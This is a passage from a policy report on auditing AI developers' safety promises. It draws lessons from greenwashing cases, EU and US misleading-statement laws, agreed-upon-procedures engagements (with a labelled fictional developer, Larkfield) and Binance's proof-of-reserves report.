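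Documents sometimes used the same term to mean different things. In some, "completeness" meant that a model's data covered all the necessary categories. In others, it meant that the audit covered the range of places where people used the system. Some researchers measured a model's accuracy and reported the result as the performance of the whole system. Two audits could therefore report on the same quality but measure different things. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

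Written criteria do not produce perfect agreement either. In the paper's own screening, reviewers applying the same written rules about which documents to include agreed on 82 per cent of the first 50, and they met regularly to resolve the differences. Auditors of AI safety commitments should probably expect similar disagreement, and could also compare verdicts early.

The review provides only indirect evidence about frontier developers. It covers one branch of AI auditing, draws mainly on academic publications, and excludes the formal standards of ISO and IEEE. General-purpose, generative and multi-modal systems account for less than 30 per cent of the documents. The main searches date from November 2024, so the review cannot show whether auditors have converged since governments and developers began to promise audits of frontier models.

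## What greenwashing disputes show about vague pledges

Courts and regulators have had far more practice with companies' environmental promises than with AI safety promises. In disputes over greenwashing, which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is, they have to work out what a company's vague statement meant, as an AI auditor would. But an auditor compares conduct with criteria, while a judge asks whether the statement misled the people who read it. A company can therefore lose a case over a statement that is too vague to audit.

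The table sorts seven disputes by the kind of statement challenged. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, and fund managers use the label for investing that takes these matters into account.

| Kind of statement | Dispute | Claim attacked | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | DWS, United States, 2023 | Analysts must consider ESG in their research | Settlement | $19 million |
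| Present practice | DWS, Germany, 2025 | A "leader" with ESG in its "DNA" | Fine, accepted | €25 million |
| Present practice | Vanguard, Australia, 2024 | An "ethically conscious" fund screens its bonds | Misleading | A$12.9 million |
| Present practice | Mercer, Australia, 2024 | "Sustainable Plus" investment options | Misleading | A$11.3 million |
| General slogan | KLM, Netherlands, 2024 | "Fly Responsibly" | Misleading | No fine |
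| Net-zero target | TotalEnergies, France, 2025 | An "ambition" of carbon neutrality by 2050 | Misleading in 3 of 44 communications | €39,000 in damages and costs |
| Net-zero target | Santos, Australia, 2026 | A plan for net zero by 2040 | Dismissed | Claimant pays Santos's costs |

The large sums all concern claims about what a company was already doing, but that is partly because of who brought the cases. Public authorities, which could seek penalties, pursued DWS, Vanguard and Mercer. Campaign groups brought the other three, mainly to stop the companies from making the claims. In the French case, each group asked for only €10,000 in damages.

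### Statements about present practice

DWS is a fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank. From January 2019 its American arm had a policy on its website that required research analysts to consider material ESG factors. *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how little the firm did to make sure analysts followed the policy. Some senior portfolio managers did not know it existed. In 2018 and 2019 the team responsible for it was one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional checks. When a larger team sampled research notes from January to November 2020, only about 54 per cent of those on shares and 21 per cent of those on bonds mentioned ESG. DWS left the policy online and did not revise what it told prospective clients.

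The firm had also paid for a magazine interview in which one of its leaders praised its in-house ESG rating tool and said that "every DWS investment team uses it". The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but the article appeared with "every" and DWS did not notice.

Under the American law on investment advisers, the SEC had to show only negligence, not intent to deceive. DWS settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) gives a higher total than the table because it includes $6 million for weak anti-money-laundering controls.

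DWS replied in its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* that the order does not find that its staff ignored ESG factors, only that the firm lacked procedures to show they had considered them. That distinction is fair, since an analyst may have thought hard about a company's emissions and written nothing down. But DWS had told clients that its analysts were required to consider ESG factors, and it could not tell whether they did. Suppose an AI developer says that every model passes a safety review before staff can use it, but has review records for only 54 per cent of its models. An auditor could not conclude that the other models went unreviewed, but could not confirm the developer's claim either.

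German prosecutors challenged much vaguer language. AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports that they found DWS's claims to be a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA" did not match reality. DWS was still reorganising itself, and the prosecutors said that a company's public statements "must not go beyond what can actually be implemented". The firm accepted the €25 million fine and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that DWS described the finding as one of a "negligent administrative offence".

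The German fine suggests that a company can get into trouble for a claim as vague as "ESG is in our DNA", at least when investigators can compare it with years of internal records. An auditor would have struggled to use that claim as a criterion, and would have done better with the research policy. AI developers make similar claims about safety, and the auditor's best course is probably to ask which written procedure a claim refers to, then test that procedure.

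The Australian cases were simpler. The regulator ASIC (2024) announced that Vanguard had admitted misleading investors about a bond fund that was supposed to exclude issuers with certain kinds of business. According to the consumer group CHOICE, about 74 per cent of the fund by market value had not been researched or screened. A statement that the fund used a screen was true in a narrow sense, but the screen did not cover most of the bonds. A developer could make the same mistake by announcing that it tests its models for dangerous capabilities when it tests only the ones it sells to the public.

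Vanguard made misleading statements about its fund in 12 formal disclosure documents, a media release, website material and an interview, among other places, according to the notice that the Federal Court of Australia (2024) ordered it to publish. Money Management's *ASIC secures penalty for Vanguard over greenwashing claims* reports that the court imposed penalties of A$9 million for the disclosure documents, A$1.2 million each for the website and the media release, and A$750,000 each for the interview, which was on YouTube, and a presentation at an industry event. These figures include a 25 per cent discount for cooperation. ASIC had asked for A$21.6 million, according to the law firm Ashurst. AI executives give many interviews, so an auditor who reads only the safety framework will miss promises that a court might take into account.

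Mercer, a pension provider, marketed its "Sustainable Plus" options to members "deeply committed to sustainability", although the options held investments in alcohol, gambling and fossil fuels. CHOICE observed that investors would have struggled to discover this. An auditor with the list of holdings could have discovered it quickly, because the criterion was a list of excluded investments.

### "Fly Responsibly" and "clean energy"

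KLM's slogan "Fly Responsibly" is an instruction to customers and, read literally, makes no claim. The Dutch campaign group FossielVrij sued over the slogan and related advertising, including offers to offset a flight's emissions. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in 2024 that the claims lacked adequate, verifiable evidence, as Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* (2025) notes. The court also thought KLM had overstated what tree planting and alternative fuels could do. KLM had already stopped using the advertisements, and the court did not order it to publish a correction or warn customers that flying is bad for the climate.

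Santos, an Australian oil and gas producer, won a lawsuit over an equally loose word. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group, sued it in 2021 over documents that called natural gas a "clean fuel" and Santos a producer of "clean energy". Justice Markovic dismissed the whole case on 17 February 2026. Turnbull, Button and colleagues (2026), in *ACCR v Santos*, explain that the judge read "clean" as a relative term and found that a reasonable investor would understand that gas was cleaner than higher-emitting fuels but still contributed to climate change when burned.

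She took a similar view of "zero emissions" hydrogen, which Santos proposed to make from natural gas while capturing most of the carbon dioxide. She found that investors would take the phrase to mean no net emissions after capture and offsets. According to White & Case's *Australian Federal Court dismisses Santos greenwashing case*, it helped Santos that "clean hydrogen" had no settled meaning in the Australian energy industry at the time.

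An AI developer could find this encouraging, because "safe" and "aligned" have no settled meaning either. A company could say that everyone understands "safe" to mean safer than its previous model. That argument might work with investors who have read a long system card, but it would be much weaker with a parent who saw the word in an advertisement for a homework assistant. It should not work with an auditor at all, because an undefined word is an unsuitable criterion even if it helps a defendant in court.

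### Net-zero targets in France and Australia

TotalEnergies changed its name from Total in 2021 and ran a large publicity campaign about the change. Three environmental groups sued the company and its French electricity and gas subsidiary. On 23 October 2025, the Paris Judicial Court (2025) found three messages on the subsidiary's sales website misleading. The messages described an ambition to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, "together with society", and to become "a major player in the energy transition". One appeared on a page listing five good reasons to choose TotalEnergies as a supplier.

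The company argued that "ambition" expresses a wish and doesn't commit it to anything. The court replied that "ambition" and "commitment" mean the same thing to consumers. The court's reasoning is relevant to AI companies because their safety documents often say what they "aim" or "intend" to do.

TotalEnergies also argued that carbon neutrality has no single definition for companies. The court used the meaning in the Paris Agreement because the company's board had referred to that agreement when it launched the strategy. Under that meaning, the world balances its emissions against what forests and other sinks absorb. A developer that cites an international standard in its publicity should expect readers to hold it to that standard.

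The decisive problem was that TotalEnergies did not tell consumers that its own scenario for reaching neutrality involved continued investment in oil and gas, contrary to scientific recommendations aligned with the Paris Agreement. Customers were misled because they would have thought that buying from TotalEnergies helped to follow the scientists' advice. The court said it was not its job to assess whether the scenario was true.

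The company argued in court that independent third parties had validated its trajectory, but the argument failed. Even a flawless assurance report on a plan does not correct an advertisement that misleads readers about what the plan is. An auditor who gives a favorable report on a developer's AI safety framework might want to know how the developer intends to describe it in its marketing.

TotalEnergies won most of the case, as its lawyers emphasise in *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* (Jones Day, 2025). Of the 30 communications about neutrality and the energy transition, 18 did not contain the disputed claims, and the court treated another nine as corporate information with no direct link to sales. It dismissed all the claims about natural gas and biofuels, mostly because those messages were also informational. TotalEnergies won on the scope of consumer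 law, and the court did not rule that the messages were accurate.

The court ordered TotalEnergies to take down the one message still online and to post a link to the ruling on its sales website for 180 days. It set a provisional penalty of €10,000 for each day the company was late with either. It also awarded the groups €8,000 each in damages and €15,000 in total for legal costs.

By the same reasoning, French consumer law might apply to a sentence from a developer's safety framework if it is copied onto a subscription page, but not if it appears only on the corporate website. An auditor who wants to cover the statements most likely to mislead the public therefore has to check the sales pages too.

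Santos had promised to cut its own emissions, including those from the energy it buys, by 26 to 30 per cent by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2040. ACCR complained that Santos's "roadmap" left out emissions from future hydrogen production and new oil and gas exploration, and relied on speculative plans to store carbon underground. Under Australian law, a statement about the future counts as misleading if the company had no reasonable grounds for it, so the judge examined Santos's grounds for the targets.

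The judge found Santos's grounds reasonable. Turnbull and colleagues report that preliminary research on the size of the hydrogen market was good enough, and the court gave weight to several years of governance, diligence and expert advice inside the company. The judge also rejected the complaint about undisclosed assumptions. In a passage quoted by White & Case, she wrote that long-range targets "necessarily involve assumptions about external future contingencies", and she thought investors would know this. The word "roadmap" also implied some uncertainty. In another extract, published in AICD's *Santos successfully defends ACCR greenwashing allegations*, she wrote that Santos might need to adapt the pathway to changes inside and outside the company, which "would inevitably occur over a 20 year period".

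ACCR appealed in March 2026, with its co-chief executive arguing that the judgment set the bar "well below market and investor expectations". On 26 August the two sides agreed to discontinue the appeal, a decision ACCR (2026) called pragmatic. The dismissal therefore stands, and no higher court will review the reasoning in this case.

### The reader, the plan and the assumptions

Both companies had plans, and both faced complaints that they had not explained the assumptions behind them. They got opposite results largely because the courts had different readers in mind. The Paris court considered a household choosing an electricity supplier, while the Australian court considered an investor with some interest in climate change and some familiarity with at least one of Santos's documents, but not necessarily any scientific training.

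The courts also used the plan differently. In Australia, records of the analysis behind it were a defence. Riona Moodley, a climate litigation researcher, says in *Federal Court ruling in Santos case is 'not carte blanche for greenwashing'* (Darnell, 2026) that a company needs analysis from the time of the statement, such as emissions modelling and board deliberations. In Paris, such records would probably not have helped, because the complaint was that customers did not know what was in them.

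Suppose an AI developer announces that it "aims to keep every model under meaningful human control by 2028". An auditor could start by asking who will read the pledge, since a member of the public may not know, as a cloud customer might, that the company's agents already work unsupervised for hours. The auditor could then look for a document dated before the announcement in which somebody worked out how to meet the goal and what it would cost. The developer should also disclose the plan's assumptions next to the promise, for example that it relies on a monitoring method nobody has yet made reliable. An auditor could check all of this without forecasting whether the company will succeed, but would have to state in the report that it covers the basis for the promise and gives no assurance that the developer will keep it.

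### EU Directive 2024/825

The European Union has since written some of this into law through Directive 2024/825, which amends its general rules on unfair commercial practices and has applied since September 2026. The Paris court did not have to apply the directive yet, but it quoted it at length and tried not to interpret French law in a way that would undermine it.

The directive treats general and future claims separately. It bans generic environmental claims, such as calling a product "green" or "eco-friendly", unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims about a product's climate impact that rest on offsets rather than on the product's own life cycle, as Columbia Law School describes. These practices are unlawful whatever the circumstances. Claims about future performance are subject to a case-by-case assessment, and a company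 that makes one needs:

- commitments that are "clear, objective, publicly accessible and verifiable";
- a detailed and realistic implementation plan, with measurable targets, dates and whatever else is needed to support it, such as a budget;
- regular verification by an independent outside expert, whose conclusions consumers can read.

The most interesting requirement for an auditor is outside checking. A company can no longer safely advertise a net-zero target and leave a campaign group to find the plan. However, the passage the Paris Judicial Court quoted does not specify a level of assurance, so "verified" could mean anything from a thorough examination to a quick review.

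The directive covers environmental claims made to consumers, so it would apply to a developer that advertises a carbon-neutral chatbot but not to safety claims about AI models. Its rule on future claims would still transfer quite well to AI safety. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to announce a roadmap and timeline for their safety controls and to hire an auditor, which resembles the second and third requirements. They have not pledged to set aside a stated budget or publish the auditor's conclusions, and a legislator who copied the European rule would have to add both.

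The ban on generic claims would be harder to apply to AI. A detergent maker can point to an official ecolabel as evidence of excellent performance, but no comparable scheme exists for frontier models. Until one does, an equivalent rule would in effect ban the word "safe". That would stop developers from telling customers about a real improvement in plain language, though some people might welcome the ban.

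### Misleading statements about AI safety

Illinois's AI safety law contains two bans on misleading statements. The first forbids any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The second applies only to large developers and covers statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. Neither applies to a good-faith statement that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

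A developer must meet both parts of that exception. Honest belief is not enough if nobody had checked the facts, which brings the rule fairly close to the negligence standard applied to DWS. For example, a developer might state in June, after a sensible internal review, that it follows its framework. In October another review might find that staff skipped the required tests on a third of its models. The June statement is probably protected, but the company will have difficulty calling it reasonable if it is still on the website in December. DWS was in much the same position after its sampling exercise in 2020.

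The bans may also start a year before the framework and audit duties. The subsection on misleading statements has no start date of its own, so it appears to apply as soon as the Act takes effect in January 2027.

California's SB 53 contains both bans in almost identical words, with the same exception. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the exception might work in California, where both sides would have an arguable case. OpenAI could say that it read its ambiguous clause in good faith and took internal advice. The Midas Project could answer that it is unreasonable for a company to announce that it has complied with its own rule when it knows the rule is ambiguous.

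Neither state copied the Australian rule that a statement about the future is misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for it. A prosecutor challenging a broken promise, such as a pledge never to release a model above some threshold, would first have to show that the promise misled people when the company made it. The company's files from that time would matter much, as they did for Santos.

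Securities law provides a separate way to challenge false statements. Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so investors who buy its shares on the stock market can now sue over false statements that affected the price, as they already could with Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Safety is a larger part of Anthropic's reputation than of theirs, which may make it easier to argue that a false safety statement mattered to investors.

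American investors suing over a company's ordinary public statements generally have to prove that it misstated a material fact knowingly or recklessly, and that this caused their loss. But a company is liable for a material misstatement in the registration statement for a share offering even if it took reasonable care. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague corporate optimism, which they call puffery, so a shareholder would have a stronger case over "we tested all five models before release" than over "safety is at the heart of everything we do".

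Companies get extra legal protection for forecasts if they include meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour, although judges have developed a similar doctrine. A promise about future safety work was therefore somewhat riskier in Anthropic's offering documents than the same promise would be in a later annual report. These rules protect people who lose money on shares. If a developer lies about a dangerous model and its share price never moves, its investors have no claim, even if the model puts the public at risk.

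### Promises that companies withdraw or rewrite

Companies can also change a promise that has become awkward. BusinessThink's *Walking the net zero talk* cites a survey of more than 7,000 business leaders in which the median target year for corporate net zero had moved from 2030 to 2035 since 2021. Part of that shift may come from companies setting their first targets with later dates, so it does not prove that companies with existing targets weakened theirs. BP is a clearer example. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas production substantially by 2030, in 2023 it reduced the promised cut, and in 2025 it dropped the goal and raised its spending on oil and gas.

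Anthropic has done something similar with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. The third version, published in February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular public risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

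That may well be right, and BP could likewise point to energy markets that had changed since 2020. But a competitor's behaviour was a foreseeable problem in 2023. A promise to pause is mostly useful when pausing is expensive and others are not doing it. Readers who relied on the old policy had reason to feel they had lost something, even if they agreed with the new one.

Withdrawing a promise does not usually make the original statement misleading. Moodley told Darnell that the test is whether the company had a reasonable basis for the statement when it made it. A company that meant what it said in 2023 can change its mind in 2026. It becomes vulnerable to a claim that it misled people if it privately decides to abandon a promise but leaves it on the website, or if it never had a plan to keep it.

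A developer could weaken its framework the day before releasing a model, and an auditor might still find that the release fully complied with the framework in force. The Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, as does California. Neither requires advance notice, so the public could learn of a weaker rule nearly a month after the company first used it.

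The Seoul commitments do not prevent this, because each company sets its own thresholds. A company can change what its promise requires by raising a threshold, without withdrawing from the commitments.

Emissions accounting has a partial remedy. When a company significantly changes its structure or counting method, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires it to recalculate its base-year emissions, so that a change of method does not look like a cut in emissions. A developer could similarly report each release against both the old and new versions of its framework for a year after any material change. Readers should know when a model passes the new rule but would have failed the old one. The auditor could check the comparison, and the developer could still explain why the new rule is better. This would work for rules about tests, dates and sign-offs, but less well if the developer had replaced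 its whole method of measuring capability and could no longer run the old tests.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

An obvious objection to punishing broken or misleading promises is that companies will stop making promises. A developer that says nothing about weapons tests cannot mislead anyone about them, so its lawyers will probably advise silence. The penalties also fall on companies that voluntarily made specific commitments, while competitors that made vaguer ones escape.

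The greenwashing cases provide some support for this. TotalEnergies decided not to appeal and said it would replace the three offending paragraphs with "a factual description" of what it had done to reduce its emissions, according to AFP's *TotalEnergies declines to appeal ruling on 'misleading' climate claims* (2025). French customers will therefore read less about its goals for 2050. A Greenpeace expert also told AFP that DWS had scaled back its sustainable finance efforts in response to the allegations. That is weaker evidence, because it comes from a campaigner and because many fund managers who weren't prosecuted also lost enthusiasm for ESG in those years.

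One reply is that the public loses little when a company withdraws a promise it had no plan to keep. A factual account of what TotalEnergies has done is more useful to customers, and far easier to audit, than an ambition for 2050 that depends on an undisclosed scenario. The Santos case also suggests that a company can publish a distant target if it has first prepared the evidence to support it. White & Case attributes the outcome largely to Santos's ability to show that its plan was reasonable.

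This reply works well for statements about present practice, since there is no need to protect a developer's freedom to say falsely that it tested every model. It works less well for commitments about the future, because a company cannot be sure of keeping some of the most valuable AI safety promises. A promise to stop training if a model becomes too dangerous has no budget or completion date, and a cautious lawyer would delete it. The public would then lose a real, if unreliable, constraint on the company.

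The White House accord is voluntary, so a signatory that fears liability can keep its roadmap short. The Illinois law requires large developers to cover certain topics, but they can still write very little about each one. To prevent this, a legislator would have to set minimum content, such as a numerical threshold for each dangerous capability and a deadline for each test.

Australia has tried another approach with its compulsory climate reports. For the first three years, it has limited who can sue over certain statements in them, including statements about transition plans, and the regulator has said it will concentrate on education. Ordinary liability returns for reports on financial years that start after 31 December 2027, according to Turnbull and colleagues. This gives companies time to learn how to write the reports while still requiring them to do so. AI legislators could offer similar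 relief for statements about future safety measures, provided it did not extend to statements about tests a developer claims to have already run. However, in three years a developer might release several generations of models before anyone outside the government could sue over its plans.

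## Agreed-upon procedures for factual checks

Sometimes the people relying on a developer only want to check facts in its records, such as whether the tests finished before the release, who signed off, and whether the published scores match the logs. They can then commission agreed-upon procedures, in which a practitioner carries out a list of checks and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The people who commissioned the checks decide for themselves what the findings mean.

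The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400 (Revised), sets the international rules for agreed-upon procedures engagements with terms agreed on or after 1 January 2022. The subject can be non-financial, and the IAASB's examples include passenger numbers reported to an aviation authority and the destruction of counterfeit goods.

### Who chooses the procedures

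The practitioner agrees the procedures with the engaging party, which is whoever hires the practitioner and may be the developer, a regulator or a customer. The practitioner records the procedures in an engagement letter, and the engaging party must acknowledge that they are appropriate for the purpose of the engagement. Other intended users can also approve the procedures, but nobody has to ask them.

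The practitioner does not vouch for the list of procedures either, but must understand its purpose and refuse the work if aware of facts indicating that the procedures do not suit that purpose. The IAASB's examples include procedures selected to bias readers' decisions and cases where an assurance engagement would serve readers better. A practitioner with doubts can ask the engaging party to show the draft list to the intended users. These rules only guard against problems that the practitioner notices, because ISRS 4400 does not require a search for missing procedures.

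The practitioner also has to be able to describe the procedures and findings "in terms that are clear, not misleading, and not subject to varying interpretations". The IAASB does not ban any word outright, but it warns against several groups of them:

- words that suggest assurance, such as "audit", "opinion", "certify", "verify" and "ensured";
- words that readers may interpret differently, such as "material" and "significant";
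- loose verbs such as "test", "evaluate" and "discuss", unless the practitioner specifies what they involved.

The standard's preferred verbs include "compare", "inspect", "trace", "recalculate" and "observe". In AI safety, "review the developer's tests to determine whether they were adequate" would be an unsuitable procedure because "review" is the name of a kind of assurance engagement and "adequate" is too vague. "Compare the last entry in each test log with the model's release date" would be acceptable.

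A finding is the factual result of a procedure, and another practitioner who carried out the same procedure should get an equivalent result. Findings exclude opinions and recommendations, though the practitioner can provide recommendations separately. The practitioner must describe in detail any exception, meaning a result that differs from what the procedure called for. The parties may agree in advance on a threshold below which exceptions, such as rounding errors, are not reported.

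In one of the IAASB's sample reports, the practitioner checks 37 large purchasing contracts and finds that the company awarded one, worth $65,000, without competitive bidding. The practitioner reports management's explanation that this was due to an emergency, but does not say whether it was true. An AI developer's explanations should likewise be reported without comment on their truth, unless the parties add a procedure to check them.

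The practitioner must also state in the report that they make no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate and give no opinion or assurance conclusion. They must add that additional procedures might have brought other matters to light, and that the report may not be suitable for another purpose.

### Independence

An assurance practitioner must be independent of the company they examine. The international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for agreed-upon procedures, although the practitioner must still be objective. A law or contract can require independence, and the practitioner must state in the report which independence rules applied, or that none did.

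The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2020), a paper by its staff, explains that without independence rules for this work there are no criteria for judging a practitioner's independence. Some commenters on the draft also objected that disclosing a lack of independence would diminish "the perceived value of the findings". That effect seems more like a reason to disclose it. A firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could carry out these checks under the international rules, so a regulator or customer who wants independence should require it in the contract.

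The American equivalent, SSAE No. 19, is similar but normally requires the practitioner to be independent of the party responsible for the subject matter (*More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures*, Journal of Accountancy, 2020).

### An invented example with seven releases

Suppose a fictional developer called Larkfield makes three promises in its safety framework. It will complete three dangerous-capability tests (biology, cyber and autonomy) before each major release. Its chief safety officer will sign off on each release beforehand. It will publish the test scores in a system card within 30 days of the release.

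A government department that buys Larkfield's models hires an accounting firm to check these promises for one calendar year, and Larkfield agrees to open its records. The engagement letter defines a major release as any model with a new name or number that customers can use, because people could disagree about what "major" means. The department acknowledges that the eight procedures below suit its purpose. The last column, which would not appear in a real report, marks the procedures an outsider could perform using only public documents.

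| | Procedure | Finding | Public documents enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obtain from management a list of all major releases during the year, with dates. | We obtained the list. It contained seven models, A to G. | No |
| 2 | Compare the list with month-end archived copies of two cloud companies' public catalogues. | We found the same seven models in the catalogues. | Yes, using Larkfield's announcements in place of its list |
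| 3 | Observe an engineer search the deployment log for every model that first served a customer during the year. Compare the results with the list. | The search returned the same seven models and the same dates. | No |
| 4 | Inspect the logs of the three required tests for each model. Compare the date of the last entry with the release date. | We inspected 21 logs. In 20 of them, the last entry came before the release date. The cyber log for Model D ended on 15 May, three days after the release on 12 May. Management represented to us that a server fault had interrupted the test. | No |
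| 5 | Inspect the sign-off form for each model. Compare the signatory with the officer named in the framework, and the signature date with the release date. | We found that the chief safety officer had signed all seven forms before the release dates. | No |
| 6 | Compare the publication date of each system card with the release date. Report any gap of more than 30 days. | The gaps ranged from 14 to 28 days. We found no exceptions. | Yes |
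| 7 | Inspect each system card for a score on each required test. | We found all 21 scores. | Yes |
| 8 | Recalculate each score from its log. Report any difference from the system card of more than one percentage point. | We recalculated 21 scores and found one exception. The card for Model F gave a cyber score of 32 per cent. We calculated 38 per cent (19 of 50 tasks). Management represented to us that the card used a run on an earlier version of the model. | No |

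The firm attaches a schedule of the dates and scores, so that the department can check the findings against one another.

| Model | Last test finished | Officer signed | Released | Card published | Scores matching logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 January | 16 January | 20 January | 3 February | 3 of 3 |
| B | 24 February | 27 February | 3 March | 17 March | 3 of 3 |
| C | 9 April | 10 April | 14 April | 5 May | 3 of 3 |
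| D | 15 May | 11 May | 12 May | 2 June | 3 of 3 |
| E | 24 June | 26 June | 30 June | 14 July | 3 of 3 |
| F | 1 September | 4 September | 8 September | 6 October | 2 of 3 |
| G | 12 November | 13 November | 17 November | 8 December | 3 of 3 |

An outsider could carry out only procedures 2, 6 and 7 and would find no exceptions, because both exceptions come from test logs that only the company and its accountants can see. A campaign group could still usefully do the public checks every month, since they cost almost nothing and would have caught a model card published as late as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

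The schedule also shows that the chief safety officer signed off Model D on 11 May, four days before its cyber test finished. The firm did not report this as an exception because Procedure 5 only requires comparing the signature date with the release date. The department would have to notice the problem itself, and would presumably want to know what the officer had read before signing.

The discrepancy for Model F may be more serious. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 35 per cent or more on the cyber test. The published score is below that threshold and the recalculated score is above it, but none of the eight procedures compares a score with a threshold. The firm therefore reports only a difference of six percentage points, which a reader who doesn't have the framework could mistake for a clerical error.

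The remedy is to add a ninth procedure in which the firm compares each recalculated score with the framework's threshold and, for any model at or above it, inspects the deployment records to see whether the listed safeguards were on at release. This is still a factual check. ISRS 4400 lets the parties add procedures during the engagement if they agree to the change in writing, so the firm could propose this one as soon as it saw the 38 per cent figure.

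Procedure 8 might be difficult for accountants, who may not know which log entries are scored attempts and which are practice runs. ISRS 4400 lets an expert, such as a chemist measuring toxins in grain, carry out a procedure, but the practitioner must be involved enough to take responsibility for the finding. Amendments that the IAASB (2026) published in January bar practitioners from using an expert who lacks the necessary competence, or whose objectivity is under a threat that the practitioner cannot reduce to an acceptable level. An engineer borrowed from Larkfield's own testing team would clearly raise an objectivity problem. The ban applies to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

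### How accurate findings can mislead

Suppose Larkfield had hired the firm itself and left out procedures 4 and 8, saying that its test logs were too sensitive to share. The firm would have carried out the other six procedures and found no exceptions. Every finding would be true, and Larkfield could put the report on its website.

The practitioner is supposed to refuse a list of procedures designed to bias readers, but may find it hard to tell such a list from a cautious one, since some test logs really are sensitive. A practical safeguard is to compare the list with the framework and look for promises that no procedure covers. Here, no procedure covers the promise to finish tests before release, which is the promise readers care about most.

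A developer can also obscure the important checks by adding many easy ones. It might agree to 40 procedures, such as inspecting the framework for a version number and each system card for a table of contents. A report of 40 such procedures with no exceptions would sound better than a report of eight important ones with two exceptions, although the second would be far more informative. ISRS 4400 allows a summary of findings if the practitioner warns that it is no substitute for the complete report, but the developer's press office will probably still quote the summary.

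Even a well-chosen list of procedures does not cover whether the tests were any good. The firm can establish that Model A attempted 50 cyber tasks and that Larkfield reported the score correctly, but its findings would be the same if the tasks were too easy or the testers did not try hard to get the model to succeed. Whether a capability test measures what it should is a scientific question that the firm cannot answer by comparing dates and logs.

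### Binance's proof of reserves

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers of other exchanges wanted proof that their money was still there. Binance, the largest exchange, hired the South African firm of the Mazars accounting network to carry out ten agreed-upon procedures on its bitcoin. Mazars's *Proof of Reserve ("POR") Report* (2022), dated 7 December, contains the required disclaimers, including that the firm expressed no opinion and that no independence requirements applied.

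The report was meant to give customers "additional transparency and reassurance". That fits badly with the disclaimers, because a firm that takes no view on whether its checks were appropriate can offer little reassurance.

Binance held about 582,000 bitcoins (including tokens that represent bitcoin) and owed its customers about 598,000, so it had 97 per cent of what it owed. But it had also lent customers about 22,000 bitcoins against other assets, and subtracting those from the debt raised the figure to 101 per cent. Mazars reported both percentages, but the agreed definition of "collateralized" used the smaller debt, so Binance met it. An AI developer could similarly agree a definition of "release" that leaves out previews.

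Some of Mazars's wording was also stronger than its work justified. It wrote that it had "ensured" that Binance's database scripts were designed to extract a complete list of customer balances, but it had relied partly on management's explanations. For some digital wallets, it only checked whether public websites had labelled them as Binance's. According to a footnote in the report, the sites add these labels on request without considering who controls the wallet.

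Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, called the report "an audit" on Twitter (FXStreet, 2022). Two months later, Fortune (2023) also called it an audit, in an article that quoted an accounting professor calling it "worthless". "Worthless" is a bit harsh, because a careful reader could learn about the 97 per cent and see which wallets Mazars had checked. In *Mazars Pauses Work on Crypto Clients*, Steinhardt (2022) reported that Esther Mallowah of the accountants' body ICAEW called such reports "better than nothing" but said they did not give investors the complete picture.

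Nine days after the date on the report, Mazars confirmed that it had paused this work for all its crypto clients because of "the way these reports are understood by the public". According to *Auditing Firm Mazars Pauses Proof-of-Reserves Work for Crypto Clients* (2022), Mazars told CoinDesk that the reports gave neither assurance nor an audit opinion. Mazars had correctly said the same in the report itself, but people still called it an audit.

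The PCAOB's *Investor Advisory* (2023), by staff at the US regulator of public-company auditors, pointed out that in agreed-upon procedures the exchange's management decides what the accountants check. The staff also warned that an exchange could borrow assets for the day of the count or lend them out the day after. A developer could likewise switch on every safeguard only for the week of the accountants' visit, so procedures on safeguards should cover dates throughout the year that the developer does not choose.

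In the SEC's *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work*, Paul Munter, then the agency's chief accountant, warned accounting firms to consider carefully what they and their clients said about such work. He called suggestions that it was equivalent to an audit "false". Blockworks' *Crypto auditors risk suspension over misleading claims* reports that he wanted firms to dissociate themselves from clients who made misleading statements, or to tell the SEC.

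Even readers who notice a disclaimer may trust a report too much. *Managing Expectations* (2025) describes an experiment that compared MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, with experienced auditors. The students could tell limited from reasonable assurance on sustainability information, but they adjusted their confidence too little compared with the auditors. The experiment did not cover reports that give no opinion, so it is only indirect evidence here. Still, if business students put too much trust in a weaker opinion, the general public could easily do the same with a list of findings from a well-known firm.

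The same confusion may now be arising with AI reports. The accounting firm Sensiba sells agreed-upon procedures reports on AI systems, and its sales page, *AI Accuracy*, promotes them under the heading "The Future of AI Trust Is Independent Assurance". A buyer could reasonably conclude that these reports provide assurance.

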